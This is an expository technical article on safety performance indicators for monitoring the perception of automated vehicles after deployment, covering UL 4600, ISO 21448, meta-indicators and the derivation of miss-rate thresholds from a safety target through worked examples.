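# Safety performance indicators for monitoring perception quality after deployment

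## Perception, safety cases and the missing ground truth

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that drives a vehicle in place of a human. Its perception component turns raw sensor data into a description of the surroundings: where other road users are, what they are and how fast they are moving. Developers test perception on recorded data before release, but the vehicles later meet objects, weather and road layouts that the recordings lack. Developers use safety performance indicators (SPIs) to tell whether perception still works as well as they assumed when they argued that the vehicle is safe. Each SPI is a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in that argument.

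### From sensors to an object list

Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, 40 metres ahead of an automated car travelling at 50 km/h. The car has three types of sensor. A camera records her colour and outline. A lidar times the return of laser pulses to produce a three-dimensional cloud of points, some of them on her body. A radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed, and keeps working in heavy rain, fog or dust that obscures a camera's view. In *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), the robotaxi company Waymo cites these complementary strengths, along with redundancy, as its reason for using all three.

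A sensor channel is a type of sensor together with its own processing. In the camera channel, a neural network draws a box around the pedestrian. In the lidar channel, another network picks out a person-sized cluster of points, and the radar channel yields a return moving at walking pace. The car now has three detections of one person, and software called a tracker has to match them to each other. The tracker keeps a record of each object over time, called a track, and predicts where the object should be when the next measurement arrives. It uses a detection close to a prediction to update that track, and may start a new track if a detection isn't close to any prediction, as when the pedestrian first appears from behind the van.

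Fusion then merges the channels' measurements into one estimate of her position, size and velocity. Engineers call this late fusion because each channel detects objects on its own before the merge. *A Multi-Modal Perception Pipeline for Object Detection and Tracking in Autonomous Racing* (2026) describes a late-fusion system for racing cars whose tracker also corrects for detection delays, since at racing speed the other car has moved by the time a detector finishes. Classification attaches a label such as pedestrian, cyclist or car, and many detectors do this in the same step as detection.

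The result of perception is an entry for the pedestrian in an object list. A prediction module forecasts her path over the next several seconds, a planning module chooses a trajectory, and a control layer turns the trajectory into steering and braking. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this as the classical sequence. If the pedestrian is missing from the list, the later modules receive no input that would make them brake for her.

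Several current systems blur these steps. Tesla's Full Self-Driving version 12, released in 2024, replaced the whole chain from camera input to vehicle controls with a single neural network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an intermediate design, in which a learned encoder fuses camera, lidar and radar data over time but still outputs explicit objects. *An Exposure-Time-Aligned Primary-Path Architecture for Autonomous-Driving ECUs* (2026) lists practical reasons why production cars still use modular pipelines: different teams and suppliers build the parts, new features are easiest to add as separate modules, and established safety processes assume components whose requirements an engineer can verify one at a time. The architecture also affects monitoring, because most perception indicators need an object list. Comparing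 sensors requires a separate output from each channel, which a system that fuses its data early may not produce.

### Types of perception error

A perception error is a departure from ground truth, which is what was really in the scene. Testers approximate ground truth with a reference, usually labels that people or specialised software attach to recorded data, and match the objects on the perception system's list to those in the reference. A missed detection, or false negative, is a real, safety-relevant object with no match on the list. A false detection, or false positive, is a listed object that matches nothing real, and it can make a car brake hard on an empty road. A misclassification is a wrong label on a real object. If the system labels a pedestrian as a cyclist, the prediction module will forecast the wrong speed and path. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception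 for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) adds state errors, such as an estimated speed that is too low.

The number of missed and false detections depends on the rule for matching detections to labelled objects. *Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) gives the example of a truck when perception detects only its rear end. The centre of the detected box can then be more than 2 metres from the centre of the labelled truck. Under a common 2-metre rule, this counts as two errors, a missed truck and a false detection, even though perception correctly located the part of the truck that mattered to the car behind it. Hoss also points out that a miss can be harmless if the object is far enough away, and that a correctly matched detection can be dangerous if its estimated velocity is wrong.

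Duration matters at least as much. For the same pedestrian at 40 metres, assume that the sensors deliver ten frames a second and the car can brake at 6 m/s². From 50 km/h the car needs about 16 metres to stop, so it can travel another 24 metres, which takes about 1.7 seconds or 17 frames, before it must brake. One missed frame reduces that margin by 1.4 metres, which nobody would notice, but 17 in a row use it up. *STEAM & MoSAFE* (Czarnecki and Kuwajima, 2023) makes the same point in general terms and proposes that engineers specify dangerous error patterns, such as the total time an obstacle goes undetected during an approach, instead of single errors.

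Perception can also fail after a successful detection. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) describes a robotaxi that hit the back of an articulated bus. Its sensors had detected the rear half of the bus, but its tracking software followed the front half and discarded the rear. A metric based on raw detections would have counted the bus as detected. In another case from the paper, a robotaxi struck a pedestrian whom a different vehicle had thrown into its path. The robotaxi stopped, lost track of her, and then pulled over with her underneath.

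### Safety cases and UL 4600

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The argument is made up of claims, which are statements that must be true for the argument to hold. In the slides *Automated Vehicle Safety Update for 2021* (2021), the engineer Philip Koopman gives the example of a top claim that the system avoids pedestrians. This claim rests on narrower claims that the system detects pedestrians, manoeuvres around those it has detected, and stops if it cannot manoeuvre. Each narrower claim is supported by evidence, such as test results, analyses and simulations.

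The wording of the middle level shows how heavily the safety case depends on perception. A car can manoeuvre flawlessly around every pedestrian it detects and still hit one it missed. If the detection claim is false, the top claim is unsupported, however good the evidence for the manoeuvring claim.

The "given environment" in the definition is the operational design domain (ODD), meaning the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system is designed to drive. A detection claim might cover lit city streets at up to 50 km/h and exclude heavy snow. In older safety-critical systems, a human operator usually kept the machine within such limits. Koopman and Widen argue that without a driver, the vehicle itself must avoid operating outside its ODD and respond safely when conditions force it out. Perception therefore has to detect conditions outside the ODD, such as heavy snow, as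 well as objects such as pedestrians.

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for the safety cases of products that operate without human supervision. Its current edition, the third, is UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023). The standard sets out the topics that a safety case must address, but UL states that it contains no pass/fail criteria for safety and sets no acceptable level of risk, so a developer has to choose and defend its own threshold. The pre-publication version that Hoss and colleagues reviewed required developers to support their claims about perception performance with at least a false negative rate and a false positive rate, but let them choose how to obtain those rates.

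Safety cases have since entered regulation. On 24 June 2026, the vehicle-regulation forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes the rules as built around a safety-case approach. The rules also require manufacturers to monitor and report performance continuously after deployment (UN News, 2026).

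### Hazards without a broken part

Much of automotive safety engineering concerns faults, such as a failed circuit or a software defect, which ISO 26262 covers. But a perception system can miss a pedestrian even when every component works as designed, because the specification did not cover the situation or the technology is not good enough to handle it. ISO 21448, on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), addresses these hazards and calls both shortcomings functional insufficiencies.

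An insufficiency does no harm until a triggering condition activates it. ISO (2022) defines a triggering condition as a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. The standard gives an example of a false detection, in which an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes. For a missed detection, Czarnecki and Kuwajima include in the triggering condition both the missed object and anything that made it harder to detect, such as bad weather or an unusual appearance.

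*Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) reports an experiment with runtime monitors in which a perception model failed to recognise a pedestrian lying on the ground. Pedestrians were a known class, but the training data contained none in that posture. After the researchers retrained the model on the recorded scene, it recognised the person at the next encounter. Because the model had been trained on the first encounter, this result is weak evidence that it would recognise people in the many other unusual postures.

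ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by two questions: whether the developer knows of the scenario, and whether it causes hazardous behaviour. The four resulting areas look like this for pedestrians, with illustrative entries:

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| **Known** | An upright adult crosses in daylight; tests show reliable detection | Dark clothing on an unlit road; engineers know that detection comes late and limit the speed |
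| **Unknown** | A carnival costume that nobody tested, which perception happens to handle | A person lying in the road, before anyone has thought of it |

Whether a scenario is known depends on what the developer has seen, so a person lying in the street moves from unknown to known once an engineer has seen the recording. The standard requires developers to evaluate the risk of known hazardous scenarios explicitly and reduce it by changing the function. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they must show by statistical testing that the remaining risk is low enough, as Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) explain in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*. They add that the size of an area represents the number of scenarios in it, not their risk, which also depends on how often each occurs and how severe the outcome is. A thousand rare scenarios may therefore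 matter less than one common one. According to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), the standard suggests 16 methods for evaluating the residual risk but none for measuring the size of the hazardous set.

### No labels on the road

In a labelled test set, errors are a matter of counting. If the labels contain 10,000 pedestrians and perception misses 120 of them, the miss rate is 1.2%. In general, with *D* detected and *M* missed,

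miss rate = *M* / (*D* + *M*).

Only *D* is available on the road, and even *D* is uncertain because some detections are ghosts. A log could show 9,880 detected pedestrians whether the system missed 120 others, none or a thousand. ISO likewise says in a note to its definition of a scene that a complete, objective scene exists only in simulation, and that a vehicle or human driver perceives an incomplete and possibly erroneous projection of it.

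People can label a sample of field recordings afterwards, but this only partly makes up for the missing ground truth. The labels themselves contain errors. Hoss also observes that when the reference comes from the same sensor hardware as the system under test, the comparison doesn't reveal errors caused by that hardware. A pedestrian who left no usable trace in the camera, lidar or radar data will also be missing from the labels.

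Crashes can be counted without ground-truth labels. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, with 0.01 crashes per million miles involving serious injury or worse, against a human benchmark of 0.21. This is strong evidence about harm but weak evidence about perception. The rate implies only about three such crashes in the whole record, and crash data omit perception failures that cause no crash, such as missing a pedestrian who then steps back onto the kerb.

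Every other field measure of perception is a proxy for the error, which nobody can count directly. *Cumulative Consensus Score* (2025), for example, describes a method that makes several slightly altered copies of each camera image, runs the detector on all of them and measures how well the resulting boxes overlap, on the assumption that a correct detector will also be stable. In controlled studies on two labelled datasets, the score agreed with standard accuracy measures more than 90% of the time on the direction of a difference in quality. But if a detector misses the same pedestrian in every copy, its results are still consistent and the score does not reveal the error. The validation also needed labels, so it covers only the kinds of scene that had already been collected and labelled.

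### Why a test set cannot settle the matter before release

Enlarging the test set does not by itself remove the need for field measurement. Testing a detector on a million upright pedestrians does not show how it treats one lying down, and another million from the same streets will mostly be upright too. Waymo, which has more driverless miles to learn from than nearly anyone, says it is impossible to find every edge case on the road and uses simulation to look for more. Simulation is limited to scenarios that engineers or their software can generate, so it can still miss others. Hoss and colleagues report a deeper objection from the literature, that no test of perception can be complete because nobody can fully specify what perception should do except by supplying a training set.

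A dataset also goes out of date as cities change their roadworks signs and manufacturers bring out vehicles in new shapes. According to Reichenbächer and colleagues' summary of ISO 21448, the risk evaluation may need reopening if a new triggering condition turns up, or if the environment or the traffic rules change. The standard therefore requires developers to define a field monitoring process before release.

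Finally, a test result applies to the software version that produced it. Waymo describes a continuous cycle in which automated tools flag poor driving, engineers retrain the system and check it in simulation, and an updated version goes back on the road. Retraining that fixes one kind of miss may introduce another. The developer can quickly rerun an old test set on the new version but cannot repeat the miles driven on the road, so a driving record built up over successive versions mixes the performance of earlier versions with that of the current one.

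## What UL 4600 requires of safety performance indicators

UL 4600 requires developers to keep checking the safety case after release. They must attach SPIs to its claims, measure them on the road and respond when a value crosses its threshold. The standard originally defined SPIs only as performance metrics specifically related to safety. Koopman and Kane (2021) warned in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* that this was so general that people tended to apply the term to metrics with little bearing on safety. They proposed that an SPI is any "metric supported by evidence that uses a threshold comparison to condition a claim". Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) quote this wording from the 2023 edition of the standard in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*.

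### Metric, evidence, threshold and claim

The metric is usually a rate, such as incidents per million kilometres, though it can also describe the development process, such as serious defects per thousand lines of code. Evidence means that the value is measured, not calculated from theory. Comparing the value with the threshold gives true or false, and a false result is an SPI violation. The claim is the statement in the safety case that the result supports or undermines.

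Koopman and Kane give the example of a camera with a 1% false negative rate. The rate is a metric, and labelled test data could supply the evidence, but it isn't an SPI because it has no threshold and isn't tied to a claim. Whether 1% is good enough depends on the vehicle's other sensors and where it drives. Suppose the lidar also misses 1% of pedestrians. If the two sensors fail independently, both will miss the same pedestrian about once in 10,000 encounters. If they fail on the same people, such as those standing partly behind parked vans, both will miss one in 100.

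An engineer might define an SPI that requires the camera to miss fewer than 1.5% of the pedestrians that the lidar tracks within 40 metres, over every 10,000 encounters on lit city streets. Meeting this threshold would support the claim that the camera detects pedestrians reliably enough to back up the lidar. If the measured value rises to 2%, that claim is in doubt.

The 10,000 encounters matter as much as the 1.5%. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, treat exposure, here the number of encounters, as a third part of an indicator, alongside the metric and the threshold. One of their aviation examples allows at most one aircraft to leave the side of the runway in a million taxi operations, a limit that would mean little without the number of operations.

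The metric in the camera example is a proxy because the lidar is not ground truth. Schubert, Loba and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Coordinating Stakeholders in the Consideration of Performance Indicators and Respective Interface Requirements*, with the example of a pedestrian at a crosswalk. Safety engineers would want to monitor the probability of a missed detection, so the engineers who built the perception function have to suggest measurable substitutes. One is the network's uncertainty, which can be estimated, for example, by running several versions of the network and comparing their outputs. Others are outside conditions that affect perception, such as weather, time of day and vehicle speed.

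### KPIs, safety monitors and the aviation term

A key performance indicator (KPI) measures how well a product does its job, whether or not safety depends on it. Koopman and Kane's example is how smoothly a vehicle takes corners. Passengers care about this, but sloppy steering may or may not be correlated with crashes. In perception, average accuracy over all object classes is normally a KPI. It becomes an SPI only when engineers set a minimum value and state which claim fails if accuracy falls below it.

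An SPI also differs from a safety monitor, which is software on the vehicle that detects problems and can trigger a response such as a stop. Some SPI violations may also trigger a stop, but others are visible only in fleet-wide records. Koopman and Kane imagine a budget of one incident of some type per 100 million km. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles that each drive 100,000 km a year would use up that budget with one incident a year. Data from the vehicle involved can't show whether its incident was the one the budget allowed for or part of a worsening trend. Even fleet-wide records take time to distinguish the two, because a fleet whose average rate exactly matched the budget would still have two or more incidents in about one year in four.

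The term came from aviation, where it has a somewhat different meaning. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), as quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, defines an SPI as a "data-based parameter" for monitoring and assessing safety performance. The target is separate and is called a safety performance target. According to ICAO's guidance, an organisation may sometimes do better to aim for a positive trend without a target value. Under the UL 4600 definition, a trend without a threshold would not be an SPI. According to Koopman and Kane, aviation uses the term for the operational phase and for safety management, while UL 4600 also includes technical metrics and measures taken during design.

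### Leading and lagging indicators

A lagging indicator counts harm that has already happened, such as collisions. A leading indicator is meant to predict harm, and Koopman and Kane's example is the number of pedestrians that a single sensor channel fails to detect. Under a note in the standard (16.2.2.6.2), relying on lagging indicators alone is not acceptable. Doing so would mean waiting for people to get hurt, and serious crashes are too infrequent, as Waymo's record illustrates, to give much warning of a decline in perception.

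The distinction between leading and lagging indicators is not always clear. A near miss is a past event, but a large number of them suggests that a collision will follow. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (Herd, Heinemann and colleagues, 2026) lists interventions by human drivers as a lagging indicator, although an intervention may well have prevented the harm.

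Koopman groups the standard's SPIs by what they measure, into four kinds. Each has uses in perception:

| Kind of SPI | What it measures | Perception example |
|---|---|---|
| System-level safety | Collisions, near misses and traffic violations | Near misses with pedestrians per million km |
| Ineffective risk mitigation | Faults and errors that occur more often than the safety case assumes | How often two of three sensor channels outvote the third |
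| Surprises | Signs of objects or conditions that the designers did not foresee | A road user whose label keeps switching between pedestrian and cyclist |
| Recovery from failures | How often fallback responses start, and how often they work | The share of blocked-camera events after which the vehicle stops safely |

The voting example shows why an SPI may have to measure faults that do not show up in driving behaviour. With three channels and a majority vote, the vehicle can drive normally while one channel is wrong every few minutes, so a developer who counted only bad driving would not notice the loss of redundancy. Finding surprises depends on people looking for them, and a later section discusses what a developer can learn from their rate.

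A metric is a leading indicator only if it predicts later outcomes, and the developer has to check that it does. Camera misses, for example, predict collisions only if vehicles with more misses collide more often. Clause 6.5.1 of the standard highly recommends that developers estimate the remaining risk from leading metrics, compare the estimate with later results from lagging metrics, and recalibrate. This check is hardest for safe fleets because they produce few harmful events for the comparison.

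### What the clauses require

UL 4600 consists of numbered clauses with more detailed items under them, called prompt elements. A prompt element may be mandatory, required, highly recommended or recommended, or it may describe a pitfall. Section 16 deals entirely with metrics and SPIs, and Ratiu and colleagues give an outline of it:

- Clause 16.1.1 requires developers to incorporate SPIs into the safety case.
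- Clauses 16.2.1 to 16.2.5 cover how to define them.
- Clause 16.3.1 covers the collection of violations and metric data.
- Clause 16.3.2 covers improving the product on the basis of those data.
- Clause 16.3.3 covers the use of other data to validate the SPIs and make them better predictors.

A passenger's complaint about sudden braking is an example of other data. If an engineer traces the braking to a false detection that no SPI registered, the developer has found a gap in the set of SPIs as well as an error by the detector.

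Other clauses in the standard govern how developers use SPI results. For aspects of the product that are difficult to reproduce, a prompt element in clause 5.4.3 requires SPIs to help show that the evidence is valid. Under clause 9.1.4, configuration management must link SPI data to the version of the item that produced them. This at least lets a developer separate the miles driven with an old perception network from those driven with its replacement. Clause 14.6.2 requires developers to mitigate the risks of software updates and to consider whether the SPIs need updating too. If an update makes the camera network report a pedestrian only when it is more certain, the camera will disagree with the lidar more often, and a threshold from the old version may no longer separate acceptable from unacceptable performance.

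The first edition of UL 4600 came out in April 2020 and the second on 15 March 2022 (UL, 2022). The second revised the requirements for sensors and object tracking, among others. The third edition added autonomous trucking in March 2023 (UL Standards & Engagement, *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600*, 2023). In *Frequently Asked Questions for the ANSI/UL 4600 safety standard*, Koopman (2021) expected an update every year or two, but the third edition is still current in 2026.

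### What the standard leaves to the developer

None of these clauses sets a threshold, which is consistent with the standard's lack of pass/fail criteria. Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard* quotes Nat Beuse, then head of safety at Uber's self-driving unit, as saying, "You can't pick up UL 4600 and design a vehicle to it". UL describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient for an acceptable safety case, and expects design teams to add to its lists of prompts.

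Leaving the thresholds open makes sense because, as the camera example showed, a tolerable miss rate for one sensor depends on the others. A universal figure would be too strict for some vehicles and too lax for others. The drawback is that developers choose the thresholds against which they will measure themselves. The standard requires an independent assessor, but Koopman explains that the assessor can come from inside the company and mainly audits whether the safety case is complete and traceable. The substantive technical assessment draws on expertise within the development team. The developer also does not have to show the public any technical information from the safety case. Two companies could therefore both conform to UL 4600 with very different thresholds for the same kind of error, and outsiders might never know. The next section describes how a developer can derive a threshold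 from a safety target.

### From a violation to a grounded fleet

Loba, Graubohm and colleagues (2025), in *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design*, describe automated trucks that drive between logistics hubs. The trucks' ODD excludes heavy snowfall, and the safety case claims that they determine snowfall correctly. A truck that fails to recognise heavy snow will keep driving in conditions it cannot handle instead of coming to a safe stop. The SPI for this claim is the false negative rate for snowfall detection.

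Suppose the developer compares the trucks' reports with those from roadside weather stations and tolerates one missed snowfall in 100. After the first month of winter, the trucks have missed four in 100, which violates the limit.

The trucks first have to record, store and transmit the relevant data, along with the software version. Ratiu and colleagues regard dependable collection as one of the less uncertain parts of the process, and most of the difficulty begins with the analysis. No truck has crashed, so the violation concerns a leading indicator, and the analysts have to judge whether it could lead to losses and how soon. They have much less time if a thousand trucks are driving on snowy motorways than if ten are.

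The analysts then look for the root cause. Suppose nearly all the misses come from trucks with a new lidar filter, which removes reflections from snowflakes so that other vehicles stand out more clearly. The filter works as intended, but the snowfall detector needs those reflections. Without the link between SPI data and software versions, the analysts might have spent months looking for the cause in the weather.

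Ratiu and colleagues divide the response into changes to operations, to the system and to the safety framework. Changes to operations are usually the quickest. The developer could lower the trucks' speed in freezing weather, use a geofence to keep them off mountain routes, or in an extreme case ground the fleet. Engineers could meanwhile give the snowfall detector access to the unfiltered data. The safety case would need a new claim that filters preserve the information ODD monitoring depends on, and probably an SPI for that claim. Loba and colleagues mention tighter ODD limits and a different set of sensors as other possible outcomes.

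They also expect that, early in commercial operation, many individual violations will lead developers only to recalibrate a threshold or the assumptions behind it, without restructuring the argument. This is reasonable if the original threshold was little better than a guess, but it is also an easy way to clear a violation without fixing its cause. If the system misses four in 100 snowfalls one winter and no accident follows, a manager may be tempted to set the threshold at five.

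Denney and Pai call this kind of erosion practical drift. Operators relax safety measures to improve performance, nothing bad happens, and the system gradually comes to operate at a higher risk than anyone approved. Their more basic criticism of monitoring claims with SPIs is that a violation indicates which part of the argument may have failed but leaves implicit how much the risk has changed. In the snow example, a fourfold increase in missed snowfalls does not mean a fourfold increase in crashes, because crashes also depend on how often it snows and how badly the trucks drive in it. The developer needs to estimate the effect on crashes to decide whether to slow the trucks or ground the fleet. Denney and Pai propose connecting each indicator to a risk model that traces how an initial failure could lead to harm and how well each safeguard would prevent it. Their worked example, an aircraft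 that taxis by camera, uses illustrative numbers.

### Why a satisfied SPI proves little

An SPI is used to find counterexamples to a claim. If the claim implies that the metric stays within its threshold, a value outside the threshold refutes the claim, but a value within it doesn't prove the claim true. For example, an SPI that counts the pedestrians the lidar detects but the camera misses won't count a person lying in the road whom both sensors miss. The metric can therefore stay within its threshold even though the claim that the vehicle detects pedestrians is false.

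Ratiu and colleagues accept this asymmetry and add that a safety case is too large for every claim to have an SPI. A safety case can therefore be invalid even when every SPI is satisfied, either because an SPI missed a failure of its own claim or because the claim that failed had no SPI.

An SPI that relies on a proxy can also be violated when the claim is true. The lidar may misclassify a shrub as a pedestrian while the camera correctly reports nothing. Enough of these errors would push the SPI over its threshold even if the camera detected real pedestrians well. Koopman and Kane's rule that a violation falsifies the claim holds only if the metric measures what the claim is about. For most perception SPIs in the field, a violation is evidence against the claim, and the strength of that evidence depends on the proxy.

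### Indicators for the indicators

Ratiu and colleagues, several of whom work for companies in the Volkswagen group, noticed that developers were using SPIs without explaining why SPIs should keep a safety case valid. They wrote out the missing argument, which requires that the SPIs are sufficient, that the developer collects and analyses violations in time, and that the responses work. They then listed eleven "challenge claims", each a reason why part of the argument might fail.

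Four of these concern the choice of SPIs. Perhaps no set of SPIs can cover a changing, open world, or individual SPIs miss too many failures of the claims they monitor. The leading indicators may not predict losses, and the safety case may be too big to cover. Another four concern collection and analysis. Warnings may come too late, causes may stay unclear, correlations may not reveal a change in the product, and other field data may not help to improve the SPIs. The last three concern the response. It may be late or ineffective, it may produce new SPIs no better than the old ones, or it may restrict operations too little to prevent losses.

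Argument before release cannot fully refute objections like these, so Ratiu and colleagues propose watching for signs that the objections are true. They define eight "meta-SPIs", which indicate how well the SPIs are working.

The first of the eight meta-SPIs records any system-level loss that occurs when no SPI lower in the safety case has been violated. If a truck crashes in heavy snow while the indicators for snowfall detection, braking and safe stopping all look normal, the developer's early warning has failed and the set of SPIs is incomplete. This meta-SPI is a clear but lagging indicator of the quality of the leading indicators, because it requires a crash. A related meta-SPI reacts earlier, when an SPI for any higher-level claim is violated without a violation below it, which could happen after a near miss.

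Another meta-SPI detects a backlog, which occurs when an SPI is violated again before the analysts have finished with the last violation. Ratiu and colleagues say that immediate contingency measures are then necessary. Suppose each analysis takes ten days and an SPI is violated every time a certain type of event occurs, which is every 20 days on average in a fleet of 100 vehicles. The team can usually keep up. If the fleet grows to 1,000 vehicles with the same failure rate per vehicle, an event occurs every two days and the backlog keeps growing, so the process for keeping perception safe fails even though perception is no worse than before.

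In the third example, the meta-SPI marks a fix as ineffective if violations of an SPI continue after the developer deploys the fix. For the trucks, this would catch a software change that solved the filter problem in the laboratory but left the miss rate on the road at four in 100. However, raising the threshold to five in 100 would also end the violations, and the meta-SPI would count that as a success. A developer who adopts this meta-SPI would also need to track the miss rate itself.

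A meta-SPI that has not been triggered, like a satisfied SPI, only means that one particular sign of trouble has not appeared. Ratiu and colleagues call their set of meta-SPIs incomplete and the whole proposal an initial step. They left validating it in use to future work.

### Updating confidence by degrees

Later papers have concentrated on what should happen to the safety case after a violation and have not tested the meta-SPIs. Loba and colleagues, who share a co-author with Ratiu's group, worked on how to revise the argument. Herd and colleagues object to treating an SPI as all or nothing, since an argument in which a violation simply refutes a claim has no way to record how much confidence a long run of good results has earned. Their method gives each claim three numbers that add up to one: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. With *r* observations for the claim and *s* against it,

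belief = *r* / (*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief = *s* / (*r* + *s* + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (*r* + *s* + 2).

Herd and colleagues applied this approach to a network that detects traffic cones at roadworks. In testing, the network found 2,334 cones and missed 106, which gives a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and very little uncertainty. They then added some uncertainty because the test data might not be representative. In simulated driving, a frame violated their SPI if the network missed at least half of the cones within a set distance, and they updated the claim after every ten frames.

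If three of ten frames are violations, adding seven successes and three failures to the test counts lowers belief in the claim by only about a tenth of a percentage point. Herd and colleagues consider that too slow for a safety signal. Their rule lets good frames raise confidence gradually, but each violation also moves some belief straight to disbelief. In one simulated scene, the network missed several cones that were probably hidden behind others, and belief dropped at once and recovered slowly. The size of the penalty is a design choice that favors a prompt response over an exact statistical estimate.

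This SPI can raise confidence for poor reasons. A network that missed four cones out of ten in every frame would never violate the threshold, so confidence in the claim would keep rising even though the network found only 60% of the cones, compared with 96% in testing. A frame with no cones also counts as a success, so an empty road adds to the evidence that the network can detect cones. Counting only frames that contain cones would remove the second problem, and a stricter threshold would reduce the first. Both problems are easy to see in a simulator, which supplies the true number of cones in every frame. On a real road, the SPI would need a proxy for that number.

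## Deriving a perception threshold from a safety target

The 1.5% limit on camera misses in the previous section was arbitrary. To justify a limit, a developer has to start from the harm the safety case allows for the whole vehicle and work back to an acceptable rate of perception failures.

The tolerated harm usually comes from a comparison. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) lists the options under ISO 21448, which include accident statistics for the target market, the safety of comparable existing systems, and the point at which further risk reduction stops being feasible. BMW's first Level 3 system drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) require it to cause fewer injuries than human drivers by a chosen safety factor, and give each hazardous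 scenario a share of the permitted total. In their illustrative figures, human driving in such traffic causes 10 deaths per billion hours, and the scenario of a stopped vehicle partly blocking the lane is allowed one. They note that ISO 21448 suggests breaking a vehicle-level target down to components but "stays vague" on how to do it.

### A budget for unseen pedestrians

The following budget is illustrative, and later sections reuse it. Suppose a robotaxi developer tolerates one collision with an unseen pedestrian per 100 million miles. Suppose also that its cars meet a pedestrian who requires a response, such as braking or yielding, once every 10 miles. That makes 10 million encounters per 100 million miles.

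A sustained miss is a missed detection that lasts until the car can no longer stop in time. For the pedestrian 40 metres ahead in the first section, that took about 17 frames. Suppose one sustained miss in ten ends in a collision, because the pedestrian usually stops or has already cleared the car's path. The developer can then tolerate ten sustained misses in 10 million encounters, or one per million. As a formula,

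collisions per mile = encounters per mile × *p*(sustained miss) × *p*(collision, given a sustained miss)

10⁻⁸ = 10⁻¹ × *p* × 10⁻¹, so *p* = 10⁻⁶.

Now suppose the car has two sensor channels and responds if either one reports the pedestrian. If the channels fail independently, each can miss up to one pedestrian in 1,000, because both would then miss the same pedestrian at most once in a million (1/1,000 × 1/1,000). That 0.1% limit is fifteen times stricter than the arbitrary 1.5%. The developer has two possible SPIs, one for the whole perception system and one for each channel.

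The channel limit depends on how the car combines its sensors. In the BMW architecture, the emergency brake needs a request from two of three channels, so a single false detection cannot trigger it. But if any two channels miss the same pedestrian, the car won't brake. If each channel missed one pedestrian in 1,000, the system would miss about three per million, which is three times the budget. To stay within the budget, each channel would have to miss fewer than one in about 1,700.

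The budget rests on these assumptions:

| Assumption | Can the developer measure it in the field? |
|---|---|
| One collision per 100 million miles is tolerable | No, this is a choice. The developer can count collisions, but they accumulate slowly |
| A pedestrian requires a response every 10 miles | Largely. The count leaves out unseen pedestrians, but these are few unless perception is very poor |
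| One sustained miss in ten ends in a collision | Hardly, because the developer would need to know about the misses that ended harmlessly. Simulation can supply an estimate |
| Each channel misses one pedestrian in 1,000 | Partly, by comparison with the other channel or with labelled samples |
| The channels fail independently | Only in part, as the section on sensor disagreement explains |
| A detection by either channel makes the car respond | Yes, from software logs and replayed recordings |

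### The Integration Safety Case for Perception

The budget treats a sustained miss as one event, but engineers usually test a detector frame by frame. Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) connect the budget to these tests in *The missing link* with the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), a template for the part of a safety case between the vehicle's hazard analysis and the tests of a perception component.

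The top claim in ISCaP puts an upper bound on the probability that, at a random moment of driving, the vehicle is in a crash caused by a perception error. The template divides this bound among "hazardous misperception patterns" and reserves a remainder for patterns that nobody has identified. Each pattern pairs a driving situation with the sequences of errors that could cause a crash in it. Its share of the bound is the product of how often the situation arises, how often the errors occur in it, and how often they then lead to a crash.

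Salay and colleagues worked through one pattern, a stopped car ahead, for PointPillars, a neural network that detects objects in lidar data:

1. **Exposure.** The automated car travels at 40 km/h and approaches a stopped car every 500 metres. At ten frames a second it moves 1.11 metres per frame, so about 0.0022 of all frames mark the end of such an approach.
2. **Dangerous errors.** Calculation and simulation showed that, in the worst case, interrupting the braking for 0.48 seconds could cause a crash. That is five frames. The tracker also keeps a track alive by prediction, called ride-through, and drops it only after nine consecutive misses. A crash therefore takes at least 14 missed frames.
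3. **Crash rate.** Salay and colleagues assumed that every approach with 14 or more missed frames ends in a crash. This is pessimistic, since scattered misses may never interrupt the braking.
4. **Misses per frame.** On KITTI, a labelled dataset recorded around Karlsruhe, PointPillars missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. Adding a 99% margin for sampling error raised these rates to 6.7% and 11.0%.
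5. **Misses per approach.** An approach lasts at most 55 frames. If each frame is an independent trial with miss probability *p*, the probability of at least 14 misses is the sum, over *l* from 14 to 55, of C(55, *l*) *p*ˡ (1 − *p*)⁵⁵⁻ˡ. This gives 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ for ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ for crowded ones.
6. **Total.** Weighting the two by how common such scenes are gives about one dangerous approach in 10,000. Multiplying by the exposure gives a bound of 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame.

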